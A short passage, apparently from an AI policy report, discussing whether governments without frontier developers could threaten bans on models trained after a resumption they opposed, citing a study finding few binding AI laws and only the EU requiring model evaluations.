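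Governments of large markets could also ban the sale of models trained after a resumption they opposed. Schwab and colleagues examined AI provisions in 20 jurisdictions without frontier developers and found that only 22 per cent were in binding law. Of these jurisdictions, only the European Union legally required developers to evaluate their models, so most of these governments would have to pass a law before they could threaten such a ban.
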